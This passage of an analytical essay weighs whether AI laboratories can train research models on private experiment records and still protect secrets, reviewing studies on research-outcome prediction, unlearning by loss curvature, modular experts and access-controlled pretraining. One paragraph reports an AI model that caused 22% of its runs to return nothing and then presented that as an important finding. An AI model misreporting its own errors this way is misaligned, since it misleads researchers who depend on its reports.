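Pan and colleagues also trained a model with 27 billion weights on half of the engineering questions and tested it on the other half, which came from different tasks. Its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9% under the strict rule. This suggests that judgment learned on some tasks carries over to others. But both halves came from the same 11 software projects, so some of the gain may come from knowledge of those projects rather than general skill.

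### What published results can teach

Every lab can read published research, so a model that learns judgment from it doesn't depend on anyone's secrets for that judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues tried this with pairs of ideas from conference papers. The task was to predict which idea in each pair did better on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

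GPT-4.1 picked the winner 51.9% of the time, even with a tool for finding earlier papers. After training on older pairs, it reached 77.0%. Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the test pairs to 25 researchers, five for each topic. A majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the human score to 60.0%. But the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time.

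The system's 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas comes from just 33 comparisons, of which it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea to find out whether it worked, which is why the test is so small and why even a modest ability to predict the results is valuable.

GPT-4.1 came from OpenAI, so its earlier training may have included private material, but it did little better than guessing until it was trained on public results. That training may have taught it something new or shown it how to use what it already knew. Training on the same pairs raised the accuracy of the much older GPT-3.5 from 45.0% to only 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because of its stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge.

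Mule and colleagues also got good predictions from public results alone, but they haven't yet tested whether their model's rankings help anyone do better research. Picking the winner among published ideas is also easier than picking among a laboratory's own ideas, since most of the ones that fail never appear in a paper.

### Judgment on home ground

A model with good general judgment might still do badly inside a particular organisation, where much depends on local standards and systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested this on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected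 or revised all of that work.

In November 2026 Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

In the first round, the models did worst on open-ended tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Some failures look specific to Epoch, such as the cluttered chart Fable 5.1 produced despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. But GPT-6 Astra made a mistake in a pilot experiment that a careful researcher at any institution should have caught. It set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Training on Epoch's past work might fix the charts, but it is less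 clear that it would prevent mistakes like this one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares next steps proposed by Claude models with those its own researchers took. Anthropic took real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's.

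Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But the researcher had made a poor choice in every case. On another 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how common each kind of moment is, so we can't tell from these numbers who would choose better over a whole session. The judge was also a model from the same family, which may have helped them.

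The researchers' strong choices may reflect knowledge of Anthropic's own systems, or they may have left little room for improvement. Anthropic also does not report whether it trained any of the models on records of its own research. The comparison therefore shows that models are getting better at this work, but not whether private experience is the reason.

In a second experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This suggests that general competence may not include knowing which ideas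 still work at that scale, which a frontier laboratory's records can reveal but small experiments can't.

### What rivals can find for themselves

A rival may be able to learn even that honestly, because the lesson of the 40 runs is about how neural networks train, and anyone with enough computing power can discover it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Newton and Leibniz, for instance, each developed calculus. A rival may not even need to repeat the same experiments. In the LM2LM study, most of the gain on one family of models remained when the training included no results from that family.

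Some of what a laboratory learns applies only to that laboratory. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, until Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag. A rival is unlikely to rediscover that fact, but would have little use for it. The lessons that would help a rival most are general, and it could find those by itself.

Finding them can still take a long time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could find an improvement as good as one human researchers had made. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen this method and could develop any technique they liked. They ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but achieved at most 15% of the human method's gains.

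This is an early result about one method, but it shows that an advance can be much harder to find than to use. Pan and colleagues read about the same method and adapted it to train their own model. The main training took about two hours on a single processor for each half of their questions.

Secrecy, then, gives a laboratory a temporary lead, and the RAND study accordingly treats an insight as having a shelf life. TasteVal allows a rough estimate of how long that lead lasts. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). If a laboratory's private records doubled its model's multiplier, the model would be about three months ahead of that trend. The true lead could be longer, because TasteVal's tasks are small and a rival may need much larger experiments, or shorter, because nobody has shown that private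 records have an effect nearly that large.

If that estimate is right, a laboratory that leaves the records out of training as a precaution gets a research model about three months behind the one it could have had.

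## Whether facts can be cut from the weights and skill kept

A laboratory that doesn't want to fall three months behind could train its model on the records and then remove the secrets. According to premise 3, this fails because whatever removes the laboratory's lessons also removes the skill. Amnesia shows that a brain can lose facts and keep skills, but a network may be organised differently. In tests on networks, researchers have mostly used public facts in place of secrets and school mathematics or logic puzzles in place of research skill.

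### Curvature for one text and for many

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed most of a language model's memorized text without a list of what to remove. Their method relies on curvature, which appeared earlier as $H$ in the formula for influence.

A direction is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. Curvature can differ between directions, and it is high in a direction if the loss climbs steeply after a small step either way.

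A memorized text has high curvature in some direction, because a small change to the weights that hold it disrupts the recitation. But different memorized texts depend on different directions. Suppose one direction matters to a single text out of 10,000, with a curvature of 200 for that text and zero for the others. Its average curvature is 0.02. A second direction matters to 6,000 of the texts, with a curvature of 2 for each, so its average is 1.2, or 60 times higher. Averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorization therefore have low curvature, while those that many texts share have high curvature.

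Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights whose training text is public. For each table of weights, the procedure was:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. Record the numbers that enter the table, and how fast the loss changes as each number leaving the table changes.
2. Find the patterns that recur in the inputs ($v_j$) and in the loss's response to the outputs ($u_i$), and measure the strength of each.
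3. Rewrite the table as a sum of simple pieces, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern.
4. Multiply the strengths of the two patterns to estimate the average curvature of each piece.
5. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

The edited table is

$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

where $W$ is the original table and $S$ is the set of pairs that survive step 5. The bracket measures how much of each piece the original table contained.

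The researchers edited two tables in each of three of the 32 layers. They used memorized passages to choose the layers, so the method still relies on some examples.

### What the edit took out

Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized web passages word for word for 48 tokens, and afterwards it could continue only 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method that learns from examples of what to forget did about as well on the web passages (6.0%), but it had not trained on the quotations, and the model could still recite 60% of them.

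Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Test | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The third and fourth rows share one set of trivia questions. On those questions, the model kept 83% of its accuracy when it had to remember the answers, and 95% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. So it had mainly lost facts, and could still understand the questions and find the answers on the page.

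Rare facts suffered far more than common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. (The researchers judged how common each kind of fact was from an earlier OLMo model, so the ranking is approximate.)

They also tried the edit on an image classifier trained with wrong labels on 10% of its pictures. The classifier had memorized most of these errors. After the edit, it repeated the wrong label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct one for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. It also classified new pictures more accurately. The wrong labels resemble a laboratory's lucky results, which a model can also memorize and would work better without.

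These results count against the argument, because editing a trained network can remove most of its ability to recite while keeping nearly all of its ability to reason. If the reciter in the 40-run example had memorized its memo word for word, this edit would probably stop it from repeating the memo.

### A skill that behaved like a fact

Arithmetic is a skill, though, and the edit damaged it more than it damaged most recall of facts. In a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model worked out the right numbers, 20, 80 and 160, in the same words as before the edit, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy at counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, while accuracy at evaluating expressions such as "true and false" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

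The edit therefore separates directions used across many texts from those used in few, which only partly matches the division between skills and facts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on narrowly used directions, either because the model has memorized many sums or because exact calculation needs specialized machinery. The second explanation would fit better with Ruis and colleagues' finding that models learn arithmetic from worked procedures. It would also mean that deleting rarely used directions can destroy real competence.

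Some of the pattern may come from damage in general, since arithmetic and the recall of chief executives might have failed first however the model was damaged. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise and standard compression methods. Within a model, abilities that need only a short answer failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90). Facts with rare answers failed before those with common answers, and adding four numbers failed before adding two.

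The competing method disturbed the model's predictions of ordinary text slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model kept 98% of its accuracy on the trivia questions and 90% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83% and 66% after the curvature edit. Removing flat directions was therefore particularly bad for facts and arithmetic.

Other compression studies have found the reverse order. *UniComp* (2026) reports that knowledge held up well while mathematics and scientific reasoning deteriorated. Wang and Bagci trace many such disagreements to scoring, because a model can gain marks by guessing on a multiple-choice test but not when it has to write the answer. They could recalculate 13 published rankings, either by correcting for guessing or by using a single answer format, and in nine of them the difference shrank, vanished or reversed. Merullo and colleagues also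 compared abilities across formats, so the exact gaps in their results deserve some caution.

Wang and Bagci's order also did not hold for longer answers, such as code and written reasoning. A research proposal is a long answer, so its place in the order is hard to predict from any of these results.

### Where research judgment might fall

Nobody has placed research taste on Merullo and colleagues' scale. The edit would give a laboratory a model that kept its research taste and lost the secrets only if the taste used widely shared directions in the weights and the secrets used narrow ones.

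For some secrets, it is plausible that the fact can be cut and the skill kept. The lesson about easy-to-hard ordering comes from 20 of the thousands of comparisons, so it is more like the name of a chief executive than the name of a large city. The edit might remove it without changing the ranker's other judgments.

The edit may not remove a laboratory's most valuable methods. Suppose the company in the example has a secret way of telling from a small run whether a large one will succeed, and has used it in thousands of experiments. A model trained on those experiments would use the method in judging almost every proposal. Inside the network, the method might look like a common fact or a general skill, and the edit would then leave it in place. Premise 3 could well be true for a secret like that, and more useful secrets would be harder to remove.

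The result would also depend on the text used to measure curvature. Merullo and colleagues used ordinary text, in which few passages call for research judgment. A direction used in every research question could look flat on that text, and the edit would delete it along with the trivia. If the laboratory measured curvature on its own experimental records instead, the same direction would have high curvature and the edit would keep it, but the edit would also keep any secret method that recurs in those records.

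The kind of training may also matter. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the method that trained Lin and colleagues' proposer. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided changing a model's principal weights, the largest entries in a simplified copy of each weight table. When the researchers let it change only those weights, training went worse than under any other restriction they tried. They also found that reinforcement learning avoided these weights in agents trained to search the web or repair software.

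Zhu and colleagues argue that principal weights lie in directions of high curvature, so reinforcement learning mainly changes the model along flatter ones. If that is right, an edit that deletes flat directions could remove a proposer's new judgment and leave its older general knowledge intact. This is still a guess, because they used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature, which would have taken too much computation to measure directly. A direction can also be flat by one measure and steep by the other.

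### One fact held in several places

A laboratory might prefer to remove its secrets one by one. That is easiest if the model stores each fact in a single place, as a database does. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that models often don't store facts this way.

Researchers took 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and asked about each in six ways, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model stored each fact only once, then as soon as it could answer correctly in one form, it should do so in every other form it could already handle. They checked this at 105 points in the training of a model with 7 billion weights. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model failed to answer correctly in the second form when it should have.

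For each fact and each form of question, they then used a program to search finished models for a small set of components whose removal would ruin only that answer. In one model, they switched off the components they had found for countries' official languages. Accuracy on the targeted form fell by 29% to 89%, depending on the form. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other forms and on other facts in the same form.

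This is further evidence against premise 3, at least for simple facts, since the researchers could remove something as small as one answer to one kind of question. But a successful removal can be misleading. A laboratory might train its model to forget the memo about easy-to-hard ordering and confirm that it no longer answers questions about the memo, yet the model's rankings of proposals might still reflect what the memo said.

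Ranking is a kind of multiple choice, and models that had learned a fact by choosing between answers often couldn't produce it unaided. In the 7-billion-weight model, facts learned this way carried over to questions that required producing the answer in at most 42% of cases, while facts learned by producing the answer carried over to other kinds of question in 40% to 90%. The ranker would behave this way if it had learned which proposal was worse but couldn't say why. Facts held in multiple-choice form were also harder to remove cleanly. On a scale where 0 means that removal destroyed the target and touched nothing else, they scored 0.21 on average, compared with 0.11 for facts held in a form that required producing the answer.

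In one test, removing facts from the weights lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it could reason in writing first. The model apparently reached the facts through components used for other forms of question.

A model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from others it still has. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this problem and proposes removing enough of the supporting facts that the secret can't be inferred from what remains. In the 40-run example, the laboratory would have to remove the results at the separate model sizes as well as the conclusion, since anyone with the results can draw the conclusion again. But those results may also support other judgments that the laboratory wants to keep.

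Removing many facts, as a laboratory with thousands of lessons would have to do, makes the side effects worse. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), researchers removed five facts one after another, and accuracy on the first fell from 54.2% after one removal to 27.2% after five. Answers to related questions also got worse.

Nearly all of this work concerns very simple facts, such as a country's capital. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) covers claims closer to a laboratory's secrets. One example is the machine-learning finding that training a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better at ranking skills for English titles and worse for titles in other languages. After each of five unlearning treatments, the tested model called this true statement false. A research model in that state would steer its users away from the right answer, which is worse than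 not knowing it.

In another example, a treated model still accepted two statements as true but no longer recognised that one explained the other. Research judgment depends heavily on connections like this, so we would expect such damage if premise 3 is true, but a handful of examples can't show how common it is.

### What a model computes before it answers

If facts and skills used different machinery, a model's internal activity should differ between recall and reasoning. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in three models. They recorded each model's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question, and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from them.

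On two tests of factual knowledge, the classifier became steadily more accurate from the middle layers onwards. On a logic test and a mathematics test, it did little better than always picking the most common answer for two of the models. The result was less clear for the third, Qwen2.5, where the classifier beat that baseline by 18 percentage points on logic, nearly as much as the 22 points on one of the factual tests.

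This difference could be one of timing, and needn't mean that facts and reasoning occupy different weights. A model can look up a fact while it reads the question, but it may have to write out several steps before the answer to a mathematics problem exists anywhere inside it. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference between factual and reasoning tests in how many internal values were close to zero in the lowest layers. The figures changed considerably when they added the same closing word to every question. They never altered or removed any part of a model, so they present all their results as associations.

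The method might not classify the ranker's judgment as reasoning. A model that outputs only the winner's name must compute its verdict before it writes anything, so the classifier could probably read that verdict from the model's activations, as it could with a remembered fact.

### The attempt at a logic core

In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) tried to produce a "pure neural logic core", a model that reasons well but gets its facts from the prompt. Premise 3 rules out such a model. They took an ordinary model and trained the facts out of it, whereas some other designs keep knowledge outside the model from the start.

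The training changed the model so that a simple classifier would fail to identify each fact from the model's internal numbers at layer 20. It penalized correct answers when the prompt didn't contain them and rewarded correct answers when it did. It also kept the model's predictions close to those of the original, so that the model would still write coherently.

On the facts it targeted, the method worked:

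| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled without help | 100% | 0% |
| Facts the classifier could identify | 93.3% | 6.7% |

The 6.7% equals chance, because there were only 15 facts, each matching a city with its country. When the prompt supplied the answer, the edited model used it correctly every time. The model was Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, tiny by current standards.

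Peng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect reasoning to survive. Training against a fact moves the weights along one gradient, and getting better at reasoning would move them along another. If the two are nearly at right angles, a small step along the first hardly affects the second:

$$|\Delta L_{\text{logic}}| \le \eta\,\delta\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{fact}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{logic}}\rVert$$

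The left side is the change in the loss on reasoning, $\eta$ is the step size, and the double bars denote each gradient's length. $\delta$ is 0 if the gradients are at right angles and 1 if they are parallel. (The full formula has another term, which is negligible for small steps.) With gradients of length 1 and 2, a step of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.11$, the reasoning loss changes by at most 0.0022. It could change by 0.02 if the gradients were parallel.

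Peng and colleagues measured the 0.11 between recalling facts and finding answers in a prompt, not for reasoning. The bound also covers only one small step, whereas the training made 50 passes through the facts. Still, a laboratory could easily measure the same angle between the gradient for stating a secret and the gradient for ranking proposals. If the two were almost parallel, that would be a warning that removing the secret would damage the ranking.

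The evidence that reasoning survived consists of two school mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues print the model's answers from before and after the edit. They note that the edited model had begun to number its steps, which they interpret as a possible sign of better reasoning, but they give no accuracy score. The original model's printed answers both reach the correct result, while the edited model's break off before the end.

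The choice of facts makes the test even easier to pass. Knowing that Paris is in France doesn't help a model calculate babysitting wages, so removing that fact shouldn't hurt its arithmetic. Premise 3, however, concerns facts that the skill uses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would remove mathematical facts and then examine mathematics. They also accept that the facts about cities may survive in other layers, or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. The experiment establishes that training can suppress a few unrelated facts in a small model, which falls far short of showing that a core can reason without facts.

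### Skills that come back

Suppression and removal can look the same until someone trains the model again. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed anything, and they expect that memorized text might return after further training. The difference matters most if a thief copies the weights, because the thief can train them further.

With skills, it is already hard to decide what to delete. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", introduces the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from certain data and that extends beyond the examples in it. A model can keep such an ability after it stops repeating the data. The ranker's judgment would be a derived capability, gained from the 40 runs.

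Chess experiments suggest that such abilities are hard to erase even when targeted directly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers taught small models to play, then removed a skill in several ways, such as training against it or disrupting the model's internal representation of it. Models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training text to learn it as models that were relearning it.

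Some of the models regained the skill after very little retraining. The researchers had trained them to protect the king badly, then resumed ordinary training while withholding the answers for positions in which the king was in check. Within 12 training steps, the models' king safety score had recovered to between 0.81 and 0.91. The same training changed the scores of models that had never learned the skill by less than 0.03. If research judgment behaves like this, a thief could recover much of what a laboratory had removed without any of its experimental records.

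## Keeping the experiments outside the main model

A laboratory can train its research model on other material, keep its experimental records in a guarded library, and add the relevant records to the prompt when someone with clearance asks a question. Because the model was never trained on the laboratory's secrets, they don't have to be removed from it. The companies German describes handle intelligence files this way.

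If this works for research judgment too, the argument fails at premise 2, because the laboratory's own results stay out of the weights. Need-to-know rules then apply again, since a record is a document. Software at Dr. Chen's company could log every ALPINE record it put into a prompt, so the transfer log would no longer be empty. It could also refuse to add a record for anyone without ALPINE clearance.

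### Predictions from records in the prompt

*Language Models as AI Research World Models*, by much of the team that later built LM2LM, studies how much a model gains from records that it only reads. The researchers collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research environments, each consisting of a starting model or system, its data, its computing budget and the test that measures success. Six environments concern the initial training of language models, two concern later training, and one concerns the speed of a finished model. The experiments would have taken almost 20 years on a single H100 processor.

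The predictor was Claude Opus 5, and its weights stayed the same throughout. It received a description of an environment and a proposed change, sometimes with past records, and predicted how much the change would help.

The researchers scored the predictions mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the proposals with the real one. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

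$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals and $d_i$ is how many places proposal $i$ was out. Suppose a model predicts the order A, B, C, D and the real order is B, A, C, D. Two proposals are out by one place each, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the real order is D, A, B, C, the sum is 12 and the correlation falls to −0.2, even though the model had three of the four in the right sequence.

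In the first test, the records came from the same environment as the new proposals.

| Environment | Records in the prompt | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (OLMo3) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
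| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The average rose from 0.506 to 0.774.

In the second test, Opus 5 saw 244 records from four environments other than the one it was tested on. The researchers had first removed the test proposals and anything close to them. Across five environments, the average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. The starting figure is higher than before because the environments and proposals were different. All five correlations improved, but for two the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

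The researchers also tested 13 language models on the OLMo3 environment. Their correlations ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without records and from 0.638 to 0.896 with records from that environment, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892. Someone who stole only the weights would therefore miss much of what made these predictions good, at least in this environment.

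Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much a clearance rule would reduce the benefit of past records. Opus 5 chose 24 OLMo3 experiments over eight rounds, learning the results as it went. Its best find was on average 15.8% better when it started with 244 OLMo3 records than when it started with none, and 11.6% better when it started with 244 records from the other environments. A researcher cleared for the other projects but not for this one would have kept about three-quarters of the benefit. That estimate comes from five trials in a single environment.

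Reading the records again for every question is affordable. Sixteen predictions cost about $6.30, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment.

### An optimizer that was already in the recipe

The researchers gave the same records to a much simpler predictor, which finds the past experiments most similar to a proposal and predicts the median of their gains. Within an environment, it worked slightly better on average than Opus 5 without records. Across environments, it did far worse, with an average correlation of 0.36 against 0.63.

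For example, the simple predictor failed on a proposal to try a variant of the Muon optimizer in the Nanochat environment. It forecast a gain of 0.018 bits per byte because similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments. But Nanochat's standard recipe already uses Muon, so it already had whatever benefit comes from adopting it, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

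A library of records isn't research judgment, because whoever uses it has to recognise which results apply to the case at hand, much as Ryle's chess player has to see which maxim fits the position. Opus 5 could do this because it already had a good deal of judgment in its weights.

The study shows that a laboratory can add its own results to a competent model without changing the weights, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a model that competent without some laboratory's secrets. Nanochat is a public project, so Opus 5 may have learned about its optimizer from public text. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 5 on private experiments, as it may have done with Opus 5.5.

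### Choosing which program to run

Researchers at Meta have used a language model with fixed weights to steer an AI agent while it works. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent that writes a program for a machine-learning task, runs it, and tries to improve on the result. In the modified version, the agent writes 15 candidate programs at each step. The language model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, with earlier programs and their scores in its prompt, and the agent runs only the winner.

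They tested this on 20 tasks, giving each attempt 24 hours on one processor. On a scale where 0 is the worst result from any agent and 1 is the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. The new agent matched the old one's final score after about 15 hours. A second version ran five-minute pilot experiments before choosing and reached 0.729. Always picking the candidate that scored best in validation would have given 0.748. The improvements were only just large enough to rule out chance.

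These scores show that choosing carefully helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the records and how much from simply comparing candidates. Foster and colleagues separated the two in a smaller test on pairs of old programs, in which the model chose better when it could see more earlier attempts. Those attempts were all at the same task, so they were more like one researcher's notebook than a laboratory's archive.

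In the same kind of test, models that only read the candidates and their history picked the better program at most 69.4% of the time, even when three of them pooled their reasoning. A model with five minutes to run pilot experiments did so 78.5% of the time. A researcher who lacks clearance for some records may be able to make up for the missing information with quick experiments. These wouldn't replace the lesson of the 40 runs, because a quick experiment on a small model gives the wrong answer.

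### When training beat reading

The main evidence against this approach comes from LM2LM, where the trained proposer's average gain on ordinary models was almost three times that of GPT-6-sol with 300 records in its prompt. If training on records produces much better judgment than reading them does, a laboratory that keeps its records in a library gives up that better judgment for the sake of security.

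The trained proposer's advantage over GPT-6-sol with records was less consistent than the averages suggest. Comparing them situation by situation, Lin and colleagues found the trained proposer ahead in only 51.7% of cases with ordinary models, though in 72.2% with diffusion models. With ordinary models, 39.2% of the trained proposer's suggestions made the result worse, compared with 29.6% for GPT-6-sol with records, so the benefit of training there came mainly from bigger successes.

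The more serious problem for the library is that its records helped little with an unfamiliar family of models. Records from other families raised GPT-6-sol's average gain on Qwen3 by only 1.44 thousandths of a bit per byte, and slightly lowered the untrained Qwen proposer's. When the prompt also included Qwen3 records, the two models' average gains were 29.76 and 31.27 thousandths, still less than the trained proposer achieved without any Qwen3 records. The trained proposer apparently learned something general from the experiments that the other models didn't get by reading the records.

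This seems to conflict with the finding that records from other environments improve predictions. One explanation is that the two studies set different tasks. A predictor only has to judge a proposal, while a proposer has to come up with a good one, and past experiments mostly cover changes already tried. For example, a record showing that lowering the learning rate more slowly helped one family is useful for judging a similar schedule elsewhere, but doesn't help find other changes to try. The trained proposer had also practised on nearly 25,000 of its own scored proposals, while the others had only the records.

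The results are also closer than they look, because the prediction study reports relative improvements. When Opus 5 picked three proposals out of 16 for Qwen3, records from other environments reduced the gain it missed by 78%, but that was a drop from only 0.00094 to 0.00021 bits per byte. Averaged over all five environments, the reduction was about 0.0013. In the LM2LM comparison, records from other families added about 0.0014 to GPT-6-sol's gain. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but both benefits are smaller than the random variation between repeated runs of an unchanged recipe (a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006). Both results may mean that records from elsewhere add little when a model reads them in a prompt.

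None of the seven proposers in the main LM2LM comparison worked like Meta's agent. A frozen model could write many proposals, and a second frozen model could read the records and pick the best. LM2LM's research world model could already do the second job. Using it to answer each question directly would be slower, but the laboratory's results would stay in the library. Until someone tests that arrangement, it is hard to say how much of the trained proposer's lead a laboratory would lose by not training.

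### Modules that can be left out

A laboratory that wants the benefits of training could confine them to one part of the weights. Many large language models already divide some of their layers into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks which experts process each piece of text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, adapted this design for organisations that won't share their data:

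1. Each organisation takes a copy of the same public model and adds an expert to it.
2. It trains only that expert, and the expert's entry in the router, on its own data. Everything else stays frozen.
3. The organisations combine their experts into one model, without pooling any data.
4. Whoever runs the model can leave out any expert.

An organisation's data affects only its own expert, so leaving that expert out removes everything the model learned from that data. Nobody has to find the relevant weights or check that an edit worked.

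The researchers simulated closed data with seven collections of text, including news, computer code and mathematics. Without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. In a smaller version with three added experts, the public model scored 8.1 on mathematics and 1.0 on programming, while the combined model scored 50.7 and 17.3. The added skill therefore came from the data and would be lost if the data were removed. FlexOlmo isolates skill as well as facts, which is what a compartment for research judgment would need. But it does not help someone who wants the skill without access to the expert.

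Dividing the model this way may reduce its overall performance. Across the tests, the combined model averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. So a laboratory loses 3.7 points by dividing the model only if it has twice the computing available.

The expert itself must also be kept secret, because it can leak the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave the combined model the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, and it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. A public model that had not been trained on them reproduced 0.1%.

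If Dr. Chen's company trained one expert for ALPINE and another for SUMMIT, each would lack what the other team had learned, just as separate models would. Combining them might recover some of this, since FlexOlmo improved on some tests where no single expert had helped. But neither expert would have learned anything that can be seen only by comparing both teams' results.

FlexOlmo also covers only ordinary training on text, whereas the LM2LM proposer learned by reinforcement learning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to extend FlexOlmo's method to later stages of training and found that freezing the shared layers made the experts much worse. They therefore let reinforcement learning change all the shared layers, then averaged the different experts' versions of them. The combined model was as good at mathematics as the mathematics expert.

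This is worse for secrecy because part of what the model learned from each expert's data now sits in layers that every user needs, so switching off the expert no longer removes all of it. The laboratory could average the shared layers again without that expert, but would then need a separate set of shared layers for each combination of clearances. Morrison and colleagues wanted cheaper upgrades rather than secrecy, and their results don't show how much of an expert's skill would remain after it was switched off.

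### Labels on documents instead of lessons

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build the compartments in from the start of training. Their method, GRAM, gives certain layers a large core and several small modules:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ stands for the numbers entering the layer, $E_1$ is the core, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts learn from it. General text updates the core and sometimes a random module. Text from a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, and in the main experiment it also updated the core half the time.

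The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a subject's module off, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model that had never trained on it, and did nearly as well as before on everything else. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The modules could also be switched on or off in any combination, so one training run with four modules gives 16 versions of the model.

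The separation held up better than unlearning when the researchers retrained the models on half a million tokens of the restricted text. A thief who stole the core without the modules would therefore recover less by retraining it than by retraining a model that had learned the secrets and then unlearned them.

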